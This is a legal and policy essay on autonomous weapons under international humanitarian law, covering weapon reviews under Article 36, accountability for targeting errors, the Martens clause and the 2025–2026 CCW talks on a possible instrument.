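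### Autonomous attacks on people

Boothby limited his argument to attacks on objects and ruled out autonomous attacks on people "for the time being". That phrase ties the exclusion to the technology of 2012, which had changed by 2026.

Ukraine appears to have been the first to use autonomous weapons against people. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck, in a "test" two years before the report. The ICRC still says that autonomous weapons are currently used against objects rather than persons. That may be true in general, but it no longer seems true in every case.

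A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 is a less direct example. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a small winged drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer, and that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop.

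The drone seems to have been aiming at an object, so the deaths do not show that it was targeting people. They also do not show that autonomy caused the crash, since a human pilot can hit a wall too. The choice of target is more troubling. The drone was aimed at a petrol station in a city, and a petrol station is normally civilian. It becomes a military objective only through its location or use, which machines are bad at recognising.

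Boothby could no longer say that nobody does this, but his exclusion has held up well on the question of whether anyone can do it lawfully. The ICRC gives the reasons in detail. An attacker may not shoot a soldier who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. A sensor may be unable to tell a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

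Planners can use surveillance to establish in advance that no civilians will be in a desert search area at three in the morning, but not whether an enemy soldier there will have surrendered by then. A tank remains a military objective until somebody destroys, captures or abandons it, but a soldier may become protected at any moment, which can be detected only by observing him at that moment. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids. A reviewer in 2026 therefore has good reason to keep Boothby's temporary exclusion and to want strong evidence from anyone who says it is no longer needed.

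### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an autonomous munition misidentifies a bus as a tank and kills the civilian passengers. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. In *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, Boothby takes the "object" of an attack to be whatever the weapon's users meant it to attack. On that reading, the object here was a tank, so the users did not direct an attack against civilians.

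This is sensible, since otherwise every sensor error that killed civilians would look like a deliberate attack on them. But it depends on planners describing the target honestly. If they knowingly loaded a profile loose enough to cover most large vehicles, they could hardly claim they meant only tanks.

Planners are responsible for their own acts. The Statute also covers anyone who intentionally launches an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. A planner who sent the munition over the city with the figures above might be guilty of this, but a prosecutor would have to prove both that the planner knew the attack would cause such harm and that the harm was clearly excessive. A breach of Article 57 requires neither. A planner who never looked at the surveillance data has broken Article 57, but failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. Boothby cites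 a view that designers' responsibility ends when the national air authority certifies the system.

Under the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the rules may itself have to pay compensation for what its forces did. Boothby cites the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. It found Eritrea liable for civilian deaths and damage in air strikes on Mekele on 5 June 1998, because Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. The commission also asked whether the person who committed the violation should reasonably have foreseen the harm. A false match over the city would easily meet that test, since the planners expected two. If a freak error occurred over the desert despite proper precautions, the state would have broken no rule and would owe no compensation. It could still choose to pay, as the United States reportedly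 did after its aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

Jensen concludes that there is no accountability gap. Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, at every level of command. He would extend responsibility to those who develop, review and approve the weapon. He also draws on the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures such as inquiries, sanctions and reforms. Part of her reason is that the intent most crimes require may be missing when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. The reprimands after the Uruzgan strike were measures of this kind and did not require a criminal conviction.

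In arguing for these measures, Dickinson concedes that criminal law has a gap. The gap is older than autonomous weapons, because a careless planner of an ordinary air strike can also break Article 57 without committing a war crime. But autonomy is likely to increase the number of deaths that fall within it. An investigator can ask what a person who picked a target knew about it, but when a machine picks the target, the planners usually know only about an area and an error rate, and a criminal court will seldom infer intent from that knowledge.

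Victims can be compensated without proof of intent, but they still need evidence, and the commission based its finding on Mekele partly on adverse inferences against Eritrea. A munition that explodes on its target destroys the best record of why it attacked. A reviewer could require the munition to transmit its sensor images and the reason for each match before impact, and require the force to keep the planners' data on civilian movements. Together, these conditions would let an investigator determine whether a mistake lay in the software or in the decision to send the munition there, though neither would prevent the mistake.

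## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and whether national reviews are enough

The conditions on the desert mission need no new treaty, because a reviewer can derive them from existing law. Governments have held UN talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Russia and the United States similarly think existing law is enough and oppose new binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint in March 2026. If they are right, states mainly need to review their weapons properly.

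Boothby's writings give this view only partial support. He relied on existing law when he objected to offensive autonomous weapons and to autonomous attacks on people, and he did not call for a ban. Both objections depended on the technology of the time, so they could lapse as it improved. This does not mean he opposes a treaty. Treaties on particular weapons are among the criteria he gives reviewers, and he says that expert manuals cannot add new criteria. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban would have to come from states.

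### The objection to a machine deciding to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), which appeared in the same journal issue as Boothby's article on remote attack, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that people and states have a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to initiate lethal force. He holds that a human must first determine, in each case, that using such force is morally and legally legitimate. His objection would still apply if engineers one day built a machine that judged proportionality as well as a good officer does.

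Asaro bases this duty on the rights to life and due process. Killing is permissible only under limited conditions, and he thinks a person has to decide whether those conditions are met. A prisoner convicted by very accurate software could similarly complain that no person had considered the case.

This argument fits war poorly, because soldiers do not owe their enemies a hearing. An artillery barrage can be lawful even though it kills people whom nobody has considered individually. The duty Asaro proposes is more plausible if "each individual case" means each attack, since an officer at least chooses which trench to shell. Even then, the duty is stricter than the law described so far. The desert munition attacks tanks, which usually have people inside. Planners who approve attacks on any tank in the area may satisfy Article 57 without having considered each attack.

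People who raise such an objection usually connect it to the law through the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Additional Protocol I contains a version of the clause, which says that in cases treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles of international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Since Article 36 refers to the whole Protocol, a reviewer has some reason to consult the clause.

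On one reading, the clause imposes a separate duty, so a weapon that offends public conscience is unlawful even if it breaks no other rule. Buchan traces this reading to two dissenting judges in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. He accepts that this reading would greatly constrain weapons that target people autonomously, but he rejects it because state practice does not support it. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. Buchan treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, and says Article 36 requires a legal review, not an ethical one.

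That seems right for a reviewer. A lawyer in a defence ministry has no agreed way to measure public conscience, and two lawyers who tried would probably reach different conclusions. But the clause could still help lawyers interpret an unclear rule, for example when they consider whether software may make the judgements that Article 57 assigns to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The broader reply to Asaro is that ethics becomes law only when states accept it, by treaty or through custom. Existing law had left experts divided over blinding lasers, which became unlawful for the states that joined a treaty banning them. This reply is uncomfortable because the states that build a weapon can withhold their acceptance. But it fits Asaro's proposal to write the duty into a treaty before such weapons spread. He believes that existing law already implies the duty, but a reviewer who disagrees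 will need the treaty in order to apply it.

### How many states review their weapons, and why

The case for relying on existing law depends on states applying it. Buchan cites a 2019 article's estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. In 2016, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, put the number with known review procedures at under 30. Both figures are old, and secrecy may hide some reviews. But Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, has more than 170 parties, so even the higher figure would mean that fewer than one in five are known to conduct them.

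Boothby holds that even states outside the Protocol must review new weapons. This duty would be customary law only if states generally conducted reviews because they believed the law required it. That is hard to show when most states have joined the Protocol, since few remain outside it whose conduct could be evidence of a separate rule. Courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and Buchan notes that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty to review.

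Boothby nevertheless finds it difficult to argue that customary law requires weapon reviews. Too few parties to Additional Protocol I seem to comply with Article 36, and the only non-parties known to conduct reviews are Israel and the United States. Israel has called reviews "the best instrument" for keeping its weapons lawful, but has not called them a customary duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects custom. This weakens the American position in the CCW talks, because the United States relies on existing law to control autonomous weapons but does not accept that this law obliges it to conduct reviews, which are the main check.

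A weaker version of Boothby's conclusion may still hold. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States, requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan argues that a state cannot do this without checking a weapon before fielding it. But this duty would begin later than the one under Article 36, perhaps after the design has become expensive to change, and it would cover only humanitarian law.

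The scope of a national review also matters. According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare more generally. He counts Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies incoming rockets and determines whether to intercept them, as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from detection to interception. Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, by contrast marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and human analysts and officers then decide whom to attack. Buchan considers it a means of warfare that needs a review. A state that reviewed only weapons and weapon systems might never examine Lavender, even though the software narrows the choice of targets before any person decides.

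### Reviews as guidance for commanders

Buchan wants reviewers to help commanders use a weapon lawfully, as well as deciding whether to approve it. He imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in suitable conditions. Australia's reviewers can already approve a weapon as "generally lawful" and attach considerations for its use.

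Buchan's proposal is also useful for systems that leave the attack to people. Where's Daddy?, another Israeli system, tracks suspects to their homes, which makes civilian deaths likely, and the military advantage of striking a low-ranking suspect may be small. Under his proposal, reviewers would warn commanders of this, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before every strike, and tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer people are there or using a less destructive munition.

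This is a sensible way to connect weapons law with targeting law, because the ministry lawyer does not have to predict each attack and the commander learns what the tests found. But a checklist helps only if the commander can observe the conditions that make the weapon fail, such as a storm. With some AI systems, even the developers do not know which conditions to look for.

Modern AI often relies on neural networks, whose developers cannot always explain a particular output. Buchan worries that a system with an excellent test record may owe it to "more luck than judgement". This underrates testing, because luck would be a poor explanation for a system making no errors in 10,000 varied trials. It is harder to know whether the result will hold somewhere else. Software that had learned to recognise soldiers partly by the dusty ground around them could pass every test in the desert and then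 mistake farmers on a dry field for soldiers. A developer who understood the software would warn the reviewer about dust. Without that understanding, the reviewer can trust the test record only in places that closely resemble the test site.

An enemy can exploit the same weakness. In Buchan's example, someone alters a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. He says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer might allow only defensive use, confine the system to stable surroundings or require direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the weapon may fail the review. A strict reviewer could therefore keep most opaque weapons away from cities without a new treaty, but a lenient one could accept the test results, and outsiders would probably never find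 out.

### The case that reviews cannot replace new rules

The campaign group Article 36 made that lack of outside control central to its 2016 briefing for CCW delegates. Only states considering acquiring an autonomous weapon will review it. They need not publish the result or even disclose that a review took place, and no international body checks their work. The weapon may affect people in other countries, whose governments have no formal way to object.

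The group also expects reviewers to disagree. No rule specifies how much human control a weapon needs, so each state would choose its own standard. States usually review one weapon at a time, and each approval can make the next easier, even if no government would have accepted the whole series at the start. The group considers this a political decision about the future of warfare, which small teams of mostly legal experts should not make for everyone.

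The group says there is little sign that reviews have stopped problematic weapons, but this evidence is weaker because a ministry can reject a design in secret. Its argument about consistency is more convincing. Several states have suggested sharing good practice, but this would not help much if reviewers followed identical procedures and then applied different standards. A treaty would give them a common standard.

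The group, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argues that clear international rules would make reviews easier and more consistent, and does not want to abolish them. Buchan holds that a state must review a weapon again when its legal obligations change, so a new treaty would require new reviews of weapons that had already passed. Whether a treaty would improve on existing law depends on what states put in it.

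### What the CCW draft would change

In 2023 the CCW's members instructed a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with humanitarian law, which a competent reviewer would already reject.

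Its measures on human control are more useful. Under these measures, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters through machine learning without human intervention. These resemble the conditions for the desert mission. If they became binding, states could no longer leave them to individual reviewers' discretion.

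On legal reviews, the December text repeats most of the wording of Article 36 but says that states "should" conduct them, rather than obliging them to. It also covers modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, and encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily. It introduces these measures as steps states should take "in addition to their legal obligations", although the review is already a legal obligation for parties to Additional Protocol I. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete that phrase because it wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

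Delegations also disagreed over "shall" and "should" in another paragraph. Under the December text, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This would have been a useful addition to Article 36, which does not specify what a state must do with a weapon that fails its review. The paragraph had been removed by September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The wording on reviews carries the same risk. Armenia welcomed that the revised draft still included reviews.

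In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. This would make Boothby's temporary exclusion permanent, so reviewers would not have to decide whether sensors had become good enough to recognise surrender. The second would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, so a weapon designed to attack petrol stations would fail legal review at once. These additions would change the law much more than the draft itself would.

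### The November 2026 conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for negotiations (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026). Support for negotiations had risen from 42 states to over 70 in a year, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that a group of African states was among those that added their support in March.

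The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, had to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

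Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International, describes the final night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements, then dropped the reference to binding elements. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". At about 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were removed.

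The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might also be seen less favourably. States now have a mandate to produce an instrument, whereas the previous mandate covered only its elements. But they could fulfil the new mandate with a voluntary document, and Russia or the United States can veto anything stronger.

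Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and those that build the most advanced autonomous weapons might well stay out. As with landmines, the outcome of a review would then depend on which state conducted it. In states that joined, though, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would settle whether such weapons are lawful, and reviewers would not have to measure public conscience or wait for better sensors.
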